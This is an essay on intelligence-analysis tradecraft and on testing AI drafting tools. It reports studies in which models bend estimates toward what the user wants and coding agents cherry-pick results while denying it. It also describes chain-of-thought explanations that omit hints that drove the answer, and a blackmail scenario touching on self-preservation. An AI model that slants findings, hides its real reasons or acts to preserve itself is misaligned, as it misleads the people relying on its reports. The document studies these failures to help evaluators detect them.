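Several judgments in the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq shared the assumption that Iraq was hiding part of its weapons programmes. The agencies judged that Iraq was continuing these programmes, had chemical and biological weapons, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. They admitted in *Key Judgments* (2002) that they lacked specific information on many important aspects of the programmes. They explained this gap by judging that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because of its "vigorous denial and deception".

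The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush set up, wrote in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It blamed poor collection, serious errors in analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions.

The main assumption was that Iraq still had weapons programmes and was hiding them. This was reasonable to suspect. Defenders of the agencies told the WMD Commission that Saddam Hussein had used such weapons, had deceived inspectors before and had repeatedly obstructed them, and they asked how anyone could have concluded that he had no weapons. The estimate was plausible because it agreed with what most people knew about Iraq.

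Under this assumption, finding little was only weak evidence against a hidden programme, as in Heuer's example of India's nuclear tests, but it could not be evidence for one. Suppose analysts put the probability of a hidden programme at 80%, and a search finds nothing. If Iraq would have hidden a programme perfectly, the search would find nothing whether or not one existed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. If a search would have missed a real programme half the time, the probability falls to 67%. Whatever figures are used, the probability cannot rise, assuming that a search finds nothing when there is nothing to find.

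Yet the agencies presented the gap in their evidence as a finding. *Explaining Uncertainties*, a section of the US Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, quotes their list of "high confidence" judgments. The list includes "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs", which can be true only if the programmes exist. A reader could mistake this statement for separate support for the judgment that Iraq was continuing the programmes.

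Assumptions can also affect how analysts read ambiguous evidence. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, part of the UK's Iraq Inquiry report, the US assessment acknowledged that some did not believe this was their intended use. The tubes were consistent with a nuclear programme, but Iraq might have wanted them for something else, such as rockets. Anyone who already assumed that Iraq had a nuclear programme would find the centrifuge explanation natural.

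The Senate committee attributed errors like this to a collective presumption that Iraq had an active and growing programme. According to its report, which RAND quotes, most of the estimate's main judgments went further than the underlying intelligence reports or had no support in them. The commission also concluded, as listed by OnTheIssues (2005), that analysts required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons and failed to question their underlying hypotheses. Proof that a large country has no hidden weapons is almost impossible to get, so almost no evidence could have overturned the assumption.

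The public wording made the problem even harder to see. In the estimate, the agencies wrote "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the public paper from the same month, omits "We judge" and begins the sentence with "Iraq has continued", so the conclusion reads like information.

In a key assumptions check, the analysts would have asked what information might undermine their belief in hidden programmes. If none could, because Iraq would have concealed the programmes, that should have worried them. The check might not have reversed the estimate, since a group that shares an assumption can examine it and keep it. But it could have led to a more accurate estimate, in which the agencies said that their judgments depended heavily on Iraq's past behaviour and that a mistake about it would affect every judgment.

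### Can a language model find the assumptions?

In 2025, Scott Roberts used GPT-4 to identify the assumptions in a published report by the company Strider on North Korean IT workers, according to *Key Assumptions Check*. The report was too long for the model to process at once, so his software split it into pieces, had the model list the assumptions in each, then merged the lists and removed duplicates.

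The model produced about 30 assumptions of "varying quality". Roberts thought it identified assumptions well but often missed evidence for them elsewhere in the report. A model given page 4 without page 12 can mistake a statement on page 4 for an assumption when the evidence for it is on page 12. Splitting a document this way would also hide many conflicts between assumptions, because the conflicting statements may be in different pieces.

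The trial tested an old model, GPT-4, on one report and had no expert's list to compare the results with, so it can't show how many assumptions GPT-4 missed. Newer models can read much longer documents, which should reduce the splitting problem, but they may still produce 30 assumptions when the analyst needs the three linchpins. Asking the tool how the judgment would change if each assumption were false would help rank them, and a reviewer can check its answers.

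The analyst's question can also introduce assumptions. Lumen Learning's *Evaluate Unstated or Suppressed Premises As Well As Stated Ones* gives the example of a television poll that asked what Hillary Clinton was "most out of touch with". Anyone who picks an answer accepts the presupposition that she is out of touch with something. If an analyst asks an AI tool "Why was the suspect evading surveillance?" and the file does not establish that he was, the tool should point this out. A model that writes a likely continuation of the question may instead supply a motive.

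The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) uses "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly stated question. Its remedies include paraphrasing the question, turning it around, and repeatedly asking why it matters. Asking "Does Iraq have such weapons, and what would we expect to see if it did not?" leaves both answers open. McMahon's suggested prompt, about what the suspect's activity means "in the context of an espionage investigation", is less leading but still encourages an answer about espionage. An analyst could rerun the prompt without that phrase and see whether the judgment changes.

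An agency could measure how well a tool handles presuppositions by writing pairs of questions about the same file, one with a true presupposition and one with a false one. It would need to count mistakes on both, because if a tool objected to 95 of 100 false presuppositions but also to 60 of the 100 true ones, analysts would soon ignore its objections.

### Laying the argument out in GroundWork

Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, describe software that makes the parts of an argument visible and lets a person change them. They use a model of argument by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which has six parts. In the surveillance case these could be:

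| Part | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the author asserts | The suspect was evading surveillance |
| Grounds | The evidence | He ran two red lights |
| Warrant | The rule that makes the evidence relevant | People evading surveillance are more likely to run red lights |
| Backing | Support for that rule | A study of counter-surveillance driving |
| Qualifier | The claim's strength or scope | Probably |
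| Rebuttal | A condition under which the claim may fail | Somebody else was driving |

The warrant is often the unstated assumption. GroundWork uses an LLM to extract the parts of an argument from a set of documents and link them to the source passages. It keeps this extracted record fixed and gives the analyst a separate workspace for building an argument. There, the LLM can suggest missing warrants or rebuttals, but they enter the argument only if a person accepts them. The analyst can also set aside a piece of evidence to see whether the claim still has support, much like denying a premise. If a change affects an earlier AI summary, GroundWork marks the summary as out of date.

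Three scenarios demonstrate it. In the one on intelligence, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years. She checks the answers "can" and "cannot" against five public assessments and finds that most of the evidence describes a vulnerable supply chain, which fits both. She needs to know whether new factories can expand fast enough, and the documents do not settle that.

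A medical scenario shows an unstated assumption more clearly. A researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing treatment. GroundWork finds 16 pieces of support and four against. Twelve of the 16 come from studies in mice, so the claim depends on the assumption that results in mice carry over to people. None of the sources states this assumption, and the software marks it as an inferred warrant. In the clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% on the existing treatment alone. The researcher narrows the claim to mice.

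These scenarios show that the software can represent a linchpin and that somebody who knows what to look for can use it to find one. They don't show how often it would find the linchpin in an unfamiliar file, or how many false ones it would suggest. The researchers built the drug scenario after the drug had failed in the trial, and they did not compare GroundWork with an ordinary chatbot or with pen and paper.

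The researchers also interviewed four professionals for about an hour each: a data analyst at a consultancy, a start-up executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. None worked in intelligence. The researchers found all four through their own networks and showed them a guided demonstration. The interviewees recognised the parts of an argument from their own work and valued being able to trace them to sources. But the lawyer explained that a Supreme Court decision outweighs any number of lower-court decisions, and the data analyst worried about losing the understanding that comes from working through documents personally. These reactions to the design are useful, but they are not evidence that people reach better judgments with it.

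Vink and colleagues warn that a coherent structure should be examined and is not evidence that the reasoning is sound. They also say that GroundWork has limited support for conditional claims. "Likely, if the suspect was driving" is one, so an analyst using the software would probably still have to work out the 56% separately.

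## Does the judgment change when the evidence changes?

If a judgment should depend on who was driving, an analyst can check whether an AI tool's judgment does by changing the file, running the tool again and comparing the drafts. For example, the changed file could include McMahon's second surveillance report, which has a different driver.

A judgment based on evidence should change when material evidence changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Whether evidence is material depends on its likelihood ratio, not on the length or vividness of the report.

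### What each change should do

With the invented figures used so far, the analyst starts at 10%, the bad driving raises the probability of evasion to 25%, and the copied number plates raise it to 87%. A tool working from this file should respond to changes as follows:

| Change | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a key report | Delete the observation that he copied number plates | The probability falls from 87% to 25% |
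| Reverse it | State that he was in full view and copied nothing | It falls to about 21% |
| Contradict a linchpin assumption | Add a report that somebody else was driving | The tool withdraws the judgment about the suspect |
| Add an irrelevant report | Add the opening hours of a nearby library | No change |
| Reword the question | Ask what the driving "indicates" instead of what it "means" | No change |
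| Signal a preferred answer | Add "I want to show that he was evading surveillance" | No change |
| Repeat the run | Change nothing | The same judgment, perhaps in slightly different words |

A judgment of 21% can be correct after the evidence is reversed, though it may look too high. Suppose 20% of evading drivers copy number plates, against 1% of others who drive this way. Seeing a driver copy plates multiplies the odds of evasion by 20. Seeing that he doesn't lowers them only to 80/99, or about 0.81, of their previous value, because most evading drivers don't copy plates either. A tester who expected a sharp fall would mark a correct response as a failure.

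In McMahon's test, the tool should drop the evasion claim but keep the statement that the car ran red lights, which is still true. It should also revise every other judgment that depends on the suspect having been driving, such as the visit to a contact. If the tool corrects the first page of the draft but still mentions the suspect's "counter-surveillance skills" on page 12, the revision is incomplete.

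A less certain report should change the judgment less. If there was an 80% chance that the suspect was driving, and a witness who identifies drivers correctly 90% of the time says he was not, the chance that he was driving falls to 31%. With a 70% chance of evasion if he was driving, the probability of evasion falls from 56% to 22%. The tool should then call evasion "unlikely" but not rule it out.

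The test also needs a control, such as an equally long report about a different car. A tool that drops its judgment whenever it receives a new report would pass McMahon's test but fail the control.

### How much the answer varies on its own

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so a tester needs to know how often that happens before attributing a change in judgment to the evidence. If a tool rates evasion "likely" in 12 of 20 runs on the original file and 9 of 20 on the altered one, chance could easily explain the difference, but a fall from 19 runs to 2 would be hard to explain by chance.

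*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) measured this variation on material close to intelligence work. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 had to read reports on hacking campaigns and extract the group responsible, the campaign's start date, the software vulnerabilities used and the method of attack. The reports came from a set of 350 that average about 3,000 words each. In a separate task, the models had to supply facts about a group, such as its country, from its name and a description. The study repeated each task ten times with settings that make the output as repeatable as possible.

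The scores varied little. For extraction, the interval for a model's average score was at most 0.03 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. For facts about the groups, the widest interval was 0.06, for Gemini, which recalled between 19% and 25% of the vulnerabilities a group had exploited. The word "unreliable" in the paper's title describes the models' accuracy better than their consistency. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models missed between 10% and 28% of the items they were supposed to extract, depending on the model and the type of item.

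However, runs with similar scores can give different answers. Two runs could each get 75 of 100 reports right and disagree on 50 of them, if they made their mistakes on different reports. The researchers' intervals also describe the average over ten runs, which varies less than a single run does. An analyst who asks once about one report needs to know how often that answer would change.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own analysis code, on 54 published papers three times. Accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 94.5% for Claude Code and from 58.4% to 65.3% for Codex. These overall scores don't show whether individual answers changed between runs, so testers of an intelligence tool should also record the judgment in each run.

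### Do models revise their judgments correctly?

When evidence clearly supports or undermines a hypothesis, models usually adjust their judgments in the right direction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far findings shifted models' belief in a scientific hypothesis, using decibans, a logarithmic unit in which a likelihood ratio of 10 is 10 decibans and the ratio of 3 for the suspect's driving is about 5. Every model's average belief rose with supporting evidence and fell with refuting evidence, and inconclusive evidence had little effect. But the size of the shifts differed substantially between models given the same findings. Two tools could therefore both treat the number plates as evidence of evasion, but one could rate evasion "likely" and the other "almost certain".

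Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, ran some similar tests on hospital records. They asked models for the risk that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then altered the patient's breathing measurements and asked again, keeping everything else fixed. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its average estimate changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

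| Change in the measurements | Slight | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | +16 | +31 | +45 |
| Better | −12 | −19 | −26 |

Adding neutral information changed nothing, and repeating information already in the record moved the estimate by less than one point on average. This is a good result by the standard of the table of tests. But bad news moved the model's estimate more than equally strong good news. For moderate and strong changes, this remained true after the researchers accounted for how much room the estimate had to rise or fall. An intelligence tool that behaved this way would gradually raise its estimate over a series of alarming and reassuring reports of equal weight.

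Zeng and Zhang also tested whether an earlier risk estimate affected the model's new one. They kept the patient's measurements fixed and told the model that the previous estimate had been 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising this number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points.

The researchers had set the earlier estimate themselves, so it contained no information about the patient. Some influence would have been reasonable if the estimate had reflected information missing from the current record. Even when a model was shown its own earlier estimates, its next estimate was less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error rose in all eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

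These were small models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), and the larger ones did not consistently do better. The results may not hold for the most capable current systems. The risk is still worth testing for, because an agency may well ask a tool to update last month's assessment. An analyst can run the tool on the current file with and without the old judgment. If the two drafts differ, the old assessment should contain some evidence that explains the difference. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that talk to the same person over many sessions, similarly distinguishes revision, which new evidence causes, from drift, which happens without new evidence.

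A model may have more trouble when evidence is removed than when it is added. *DeltaLogic* (2026) makes one small change to the premises of a logic problem and asks the question again. Qwen3-1.7B got 67% of the problems right at first but only 47% after the change. It made no mistakes when the change added support for a conclusion, but had more trouble when the change removed or reversed support. An even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, got 40% right after the change by declining every time to commit to a conclusion. A tool that always answered "the evidence is inconclusive" would likewise pass McMahon's test without having read the new report. The experiment used 30 problems and tiny models, so it shows what to test for but is weak evidence about current tools.

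AI graders can fail a reversal test too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the answer under review in 500 health conversations while keeping the grading criterion fixed. The grader changed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs. Ambiguous criteria or badly constructed reversals may explain some of the failures. Still, an agency that uses an AI grader to decide whether a draft has changed should first check that the grader detects such changes.

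### When the file contradicts what the model learned

A language model draws on the documents in its input and on what it learned in training, and the two sometimes conflict. If the documents report that a foreign minister resigned last week, they are right and the model's training is out of date. But if a planted document claims that the suspect's country has no intelligence service, what the model learned in training is more reliable.

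*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) studied this conflict by giving models counterfactual medical evidence, in which an implausible item, such as a toaster, replaces a real treatment. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell medical from non-medical terms using the model's internal numbers, then applied it each time the word appeared. After about six mentions, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct consistently represented "toaster" as a medical term.

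This result comes from one word in one small model, and it concerns the model's internal state, not its final advice. It is still worrying for intelligence work, where an adversary may plant the same false claim in several documents. Zeng and Zhang also cite earlier work in which models made the opposite mistake, relying on text they had generated themselves even though an outside source was more reliable.

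A tester can check for both mistakes by changing a fact in the file. If the tester replaces the minister's name with an invented one, the tool should use the new name, since ministers change. If the tester changes the distance the suspect drove in an hour to 900 kilometres, the tool should report that the document contains this claim and point out that it can't be right. Silently correcting the figure would also be a mistake, because an impossible figure is evidence about the quality of the source.

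### *Intelligence Without Integrity*

The user's preferences can also change a judgment, even though they are not evidence. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested this on fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. In the title, "intelligence" means the ability to reach correct conclusions, and "integrity" means keeping to them when somebody hints at a different answer.

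The researchers made up data on medical prices at 50 hospitals over five years, during which 18 of the hospitals went through a merger, so they knew the merger's true effect on prices. It eventually raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. The average effect across all six was 4.17%.

The task was hard because the increases built up over many months, the hospitals merged at different times, and seasonal patterns and random shocks also affected prices. Pooling all the departments and months would give an effect of about 2%, which is in the right direction but too small. The best analysis would find which departments had changed and allow for the gradual increase.

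Each model received the same data with one of three requests. In the neutral request, the user wanted "to determine" whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two, the user wanted "to show" either that they do or that they do not. The researchers ran most combinations 30 times, and those with Google's models, which cost more, 15 times. They repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses.

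GPT-5.2 extracted the conclusions without being told which model or request had produced them. A research assistant independently coded 46 of the responses and largely agreed with it. For accuracy, the researchers compared each model's estimates under the neutral request with the true effects. For integrity, they measured how far the estimates fell when the user wanted to show no effect:

Compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

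A model that estimates 4% under the neutral request and 1% under pressure has a compliance score of 0.75, and a model whose estimate doesn't change scores 0.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral request were often the easiest to shift. The request to show no effect pushed the estimates of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 strongly towards zero. Requests to show an increase generally inflated the best models' estimates. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable, and the shop data showed the same overall pattern. The researchers marked each analysis out of nine for its methods and results, and the strongest models lost the most marks under pressure.

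Allen and Peterson suggest that both things require the same abilities. A capable model can see several defensible ways to analyse the data and work out what the user hopes to find. This explanation seems plausible, but the experiment measured only the behaviour, so it can't establish the cause.

One reasonable objection is that "I want to show" sounds like a request for advocacy, so a helpful assistant might make the user's case. The researchers accept that a model may present its findings differently or suggest other analyses, but say that its estimates and conclusions should stay the same. Their reply is convincing for intelligence work, because the reader of an assessment usually doesn't see the request behind it.

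The other objection is that the compliance formula can exaggerate tiny changes. In a department where the merger had no effect, an accurate model might estimate 0.2% under the neutral request and 0.1% under pressure. Its compliance would be 0.5, although the estimate moved by only a tenth of a percentage point. A less accurate model that reported 4% for every department wouldn't have this problem. The formula may therefore make accurate models look worse than they are, but this can't explain the whole result, because the strongest models' overall price estimates also fell sharply.

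An analyst can use the design without the formula by giving the tool the same file with three different requests, one neutral, one to show evasion and one to show innocent driving. This takes three runs, or perhaps thirty to allow for chance. If the judgment changes with the request, the evidence in the file is not enough to determine that tool's judgment.

### Later experiments with directional pressure

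How far a model bends also depends on the evidence. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model summaries of four invented studies with four different instructions, and collected 30 responses for each combination. An AI judge marked whether the model's conclusion about the data was wrong:

| What the study found | Neutral | "Completely honest" | Extremely critical | Look for significance |
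|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Nothing clear, in a small study | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The instruction to be extremely critical led the model to cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 responses. This suggests that a tool told to attack its own draft, a common way to look for weaknesses, will report some whether or not the draft has any. A reviewer should also give the tool a sound draft and check whether its criticisms differ.

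Most of the responses counted in the 100% did not claim a positive result, although the instruction asked the model to look for one. They turned "this study is too small to tell" into "there is no effect", which overstates the evidence in the other direction. Balani and Panda don't name the model they tested, and they caution that their AI judge may also be sensitive to framing. Still, the rows differ widely. The model never changed its conclusion when the summary included a clear reason to reject the apparent effect, which is mildly encouraging for files that contain a strong alternative explanation.

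A draft's conclusion can also be slanted even when its figures are correct. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had two coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. They ran each agent 20 times with a neutral request and 20 times with an instruction to choose the defensible results closest to the hypothesis.

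With that instruction, Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, went from supporting the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs to supporting it in 18. Its estimates hardly changed, so a reviewer who checked only the numbers would have found almost nothing wrong. The agent changed how it got from the estimates to a conclusion. Under the neutral request, 10 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule that the agent had set in advance, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and statistically significant, compared with only 2 under the slanted request.

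Codex, running GPT 5.5, went from 3 supporting runs to only 5, so a capable model is not always easy to sway. Merely telling the agents to act as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis had little effect on either agent's estimates or conclusions. An intelligence agency could reduce this risk by having the tool state what evidence would justify "likely" before it reads the file, and then checking the finished draft against that rule.

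Newer models still have this problem. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test fixed in advance would give a statistically significant result about 5% of the time by chance. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. Asking for a compelling finding encourages the agent to search until something looks compelling, and asking a tool for the most important finding in an intelligence file could have the same effect.

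To detect this kind of selection, Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and rerun it on random parts of the data. They compare how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it picks that analysis overall. If those rates are 40% and 20%, the ratio is 2, which means the result is influencing the choice. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna had a ratio of 2.42 for significant results, even though it explicitly tried to limit its search. Across the tests, the results sometimes strongly influenced which analyses agents chose, even when the agents claimed otherwise.

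The researchers use the ratio to correct the reported statistics. A written assessment has no such statistics to correct, but an agency could still rerun a tool on random halves of a file and see which judgments it drops.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

An agent that selects its results and then denies it gives a false account of its own work. In 2020, the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausible accounts, which convince the reader, from faithful accounts, which report what actually produced the answer. An account can be one without being the other, and people cannot measure its faithfulness by rating how good it looks.

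Suppose an AI tool writes that the suspect was probably evading surveillance because he copied number plates. This explanation is plausible, but if the analyst deletes the number plates from the evidence and the tool reaches the same judgment with the same confidence, the explanation was probably not faithful to how the tool reached it. If the judgment disappears when the analyst deletes the word "espionage" from the request, that word influenced the judgment more than the number plates did.

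Deleting one reason at a time can mislead when two reasons are each enough to support the judgment, because removing either one changes nothing even though both were real reasons. The tester should delete them together as well as separately. In a related test, *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model to name the pieces of evidence that could be removed without changing the answer, then checks whether the remaining evidence still supports it. An analyst could ask a tool which reports in a file are redundant, then rerun the tool without them.

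*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes how researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning, called a chain of thought, mentions the hint.

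In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models hints of this kind, including patterns in where the correct answers appeared. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), these hints systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

Later models write long reasoning before they answer, but a 2025 Anthropic study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found that the problem persisted. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently failed to mention what had driven their answers, with faithfulness rates as low as 25%. At that rate, if a hint changed 100 answers, 75 of the explanations would omit it. *Lie to Me* also cites a study that shows some progress. In that study, three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such reasoning, though it tested only one kind of hint.

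An explanation that leaves out the hint may otherwise be true. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look at option B again and find a good argument for it, which it then reports accurately. For this reason, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The explanation would still be incomplete, and an intelligence analyst would want to know that a supervisor's opinion had prompted the second look. Searching for the hint's words can also mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

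Changing the reasoning itself gives more direct evidence. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this with four reasoning models in a scenario where a model may resort to blackmail. The researchers altered sentences in the model's reasoning and let it continue, to see whether its action changed. They also accounted for the model's tendency to bring back ideas they had removed. Statements about self-preservation had a negligible effect on what the models did, although a reader would naturally have taken them for the motive.

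### Does it matter if the written argument is sound?

A defender of AI drafting could reply that none of this matters if the written argument is good, just as a proof is valid however the mathematician found it. A reviewer can accept the judgment without knowing how the tool reached it if the sources support the claims, the draft states its assumptions and the evidence favours evasion over the alternatives. Human analysts can't fully explain how they reach their conclusions either.

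This is right for checking the argument itself. The reviewer compares claims with documents and evidence with hypotheses, and neither comparison involves the tool's inner workings. In one case from Allen and Peterson's experiment, a bad influence may even have led to a better method. Few models allowed for the gradual rise in prices, though it was correct to do so. Those that did were mostly strong models that had been asked to show an increase, and allowing for the gradual rise makes the increase look larger. A reviewer would have been right to approve that choice, whatever prompted it.

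The defence fails when reviewers rely on the explanation to learn what the tool left out. Suppose the surveillance file includes a notice that the one-way street had changed direction that morning. The tool doesn't use the notice, because the user asked why the suspect was evading surveillance. The draft gives three accurate reasons for suspecting evasion. A reviewer who takes these as a full account of how the tool weighed the file will assume that the file contained no important evidence against evasion. Only somebody who reads the file, or reruns the tool with a neutral request, will find the notice.

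Judging explanations by how sensible they look also fails when an agency uses them to predict how a tool will act on the next case. If a tool's explanations repeatedly cite behaviour such as copying number plates, managers may trust it with files on ordinary drivers, expecting it to clear most of them. But if the word "espionage" in the request produces the judgment, the tool may label those drivers evasive too. The managers could test this on 100 files of innocent driving. If the tool finds evasion in 60 of them, its explanations did not predict its behaviour, however sensible each one looked.

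McMahon recommends explanation standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They require a system's explanations to correctly reflect how it produced its output, so a sound argument written afterwards would not be enough.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) suggests a better form of explanation. It trains a model to explain its own behaviour by listing supported causes, each with a change to the input that demonstrates it, and rejected causes, each with a change that made no difference. In the paper's example, the model works through some code correctly but then gives the wrong range of outputs about 87% of the time, contradicting its own steps. For the surveillance draft, a report in this form might list two results: deleting the number plates reduced the share of runs that found evasion from 90% to 85%, and deleting "espionage" from the request reduced it from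 90% to 20%. An analyst could repeat both deletions to check the figures.

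## How reliably can people and AI systems grade a judgment?

An analyst who has checked the citations, compared the explanations and rerun the tool still has to make judgment calls, such as whether the surveillance notes justify the word "probably". If reviewers disagree on whether the draft should pass, its grade depends on who reviews it.

ODNI's evaluators use a rating scale that describes poor, fair, good and excellent work for most of the nine tradecraft standards. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people using this scale give the same report the same mark.

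### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

The researchers recruited 15 people who had experience marking essays and who held or were studying for a research degree in the arts or humanities. None had used the scale before. They marked 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it. The researchers left out the standard on changes from earlier judgments, because there were no earlier judgments, and kept the other eight.

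The raters spent two hours marking practice reports and discussing their disagreements until they seemed to interpret the scale the same way. They then marked all 64 reports over four days without discussing them.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which normally runs from 0 to 1. For a single rater it is roughly

ICC = variance between reports / (variance between reports + variance between raters + noise)

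where variance is a measure of how spread out the marks are. If every rater gave a report the same mark, all the variance would come from differences between reports, and the ICC would be 1. If the marks reflected only each rater's strictness and mood, it would be 0. The version in this study also counts it as disagreement when one rater always gives three points more than another, even if both put the reports in the same order. This is appropriate for quality control, where a strict reviewer may fail a draft that a lenient one would pass.

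The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.366, so about 37% of the variance in the marks came from differences between the reports. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 indicates poor reliability.

Averaging several raters' marks helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters should have a reliability of

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

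With three raters and an r of 0.366, this gives 0.63, close to the 0.61 in the study:

| Raters averaged | ICC in the study | ICC from the formula | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Excellent |

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, but the results still depend heavily on which three an agency picks, since the 95% interval for groups of three ran from 0.42 to 0.80.

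Removing a bad item can improve reliability with less effort than adding raters. When the researchers dropped the standard on visual material, on which the raters agreed very little, the ICC for three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as if they had added three more raters.

The results may not carry over to ODNI's own evaluators. They have more practice with the standards, which should make them more consistent, but real intelligence reports are harder to assess than those in the study. The researchers say they don't know how to weigh these considerations.

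### Agreement on the wrong thing

A high ICC does not show that the average mark is right. NeoAcademic's *Computing Intraclass Correlations (ICC) as Estimates of Interrater Reliability in SPSS* (2011) explains that reliability shows only that raters are measuring something consistently, not what they are measuring. For example, fifteen raters could agree almost perfectly if they all marked the neatness of the headings instead of the quality of the judgment.

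The raters in the Melbourne study raised a similar concern in a discussion afterwards. They complained of "box-ticking", and one said that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another described a report that scored highly without addressing the question. They also noticed that an author who gave a probability with no explanation could get a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks.

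These complaints matter more when an AI tool writes the report. McMahon suggests prompting the tool to keep information, assumptions and judgment separate, but a language model can easily put those three headings in every draft. A human author who separates them has usually thought about which statement belongs where. A rater who gives credit for the headings alone will therefore overrate the AI's draft.

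### Does training help?

In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman had postgraduate students in London use the scale, with and without training. In one experiment, 41 students read the scale for about half an hour and then marked 27 reports between them, with three students marking each report. In the other, 36 new students spent 45 minutes in small groups, marking a practice report and agreeing on its grade. Each student then marked one of 13 reports alone.

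The researchers also compared the students' marks with those of their own project team, whose members knew the problems well and had a lot of experience assessing arguments. They treated the team as experts, though its marks are still opinions.

| | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among three students (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the experts' marks | 0.29 | 0.61 |
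| Average gap between two students' marks, out of 24 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

The ICC doubled, but the average gap between two students fell by only about a quarter. Both ICC estimates are very imprecise, with 95% intervals that include zero. The students who practised together also marked the same report afterwards, so they may have agreed partly because they had settled on an interpretation that another group would not share. The higher correlation with the experts suggests this is not the whole explanation.

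Practice helped the students agree more on standards including uncertainty and alternatives, but they still disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments, and logic and argument. The disagreement about logic is a problem for McMahon's requirement, because that standard is the closest thing in the directive to a test of whether a judgment makes sense. Practice also barely changed the reliability of students working alone, and Marcoci and colleagues conclude that no analyst should produce an assessment alone.

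Under ODNI's procedure, two evaluators already mark a product separately and discuss their marks, and a third checks the result. Discussion can expose a mistake when averaging would only reduce its effect, but a confident evaluator can also talk a colleague out of a correct mark. The Melbourne researchers averaged independent marks, so their figures do not show which effect of discussion is stronger.

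### Objections to the rating scale

A post on Tim van Gelder's blog discusses the scale's problems in more detail. Van Gelder worked with the researchers behind both studies, and he accepts that the scale reflects decades of experience with intelligence analysis. His main doubt is whether it measures quality. The obvious test would be to compare its marks with an independent measure of the reports' quality, but no such measure exists.

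He also points out that the standards overlap. Much of intelligence analysis is inferring the best explanation, and an author cannot do this well without assessing the alternatives. A draft that ignores the lost driver therefore has a fault under both the alternatives and logic standards, and one rater may deduct marks twice while another deducts them once.

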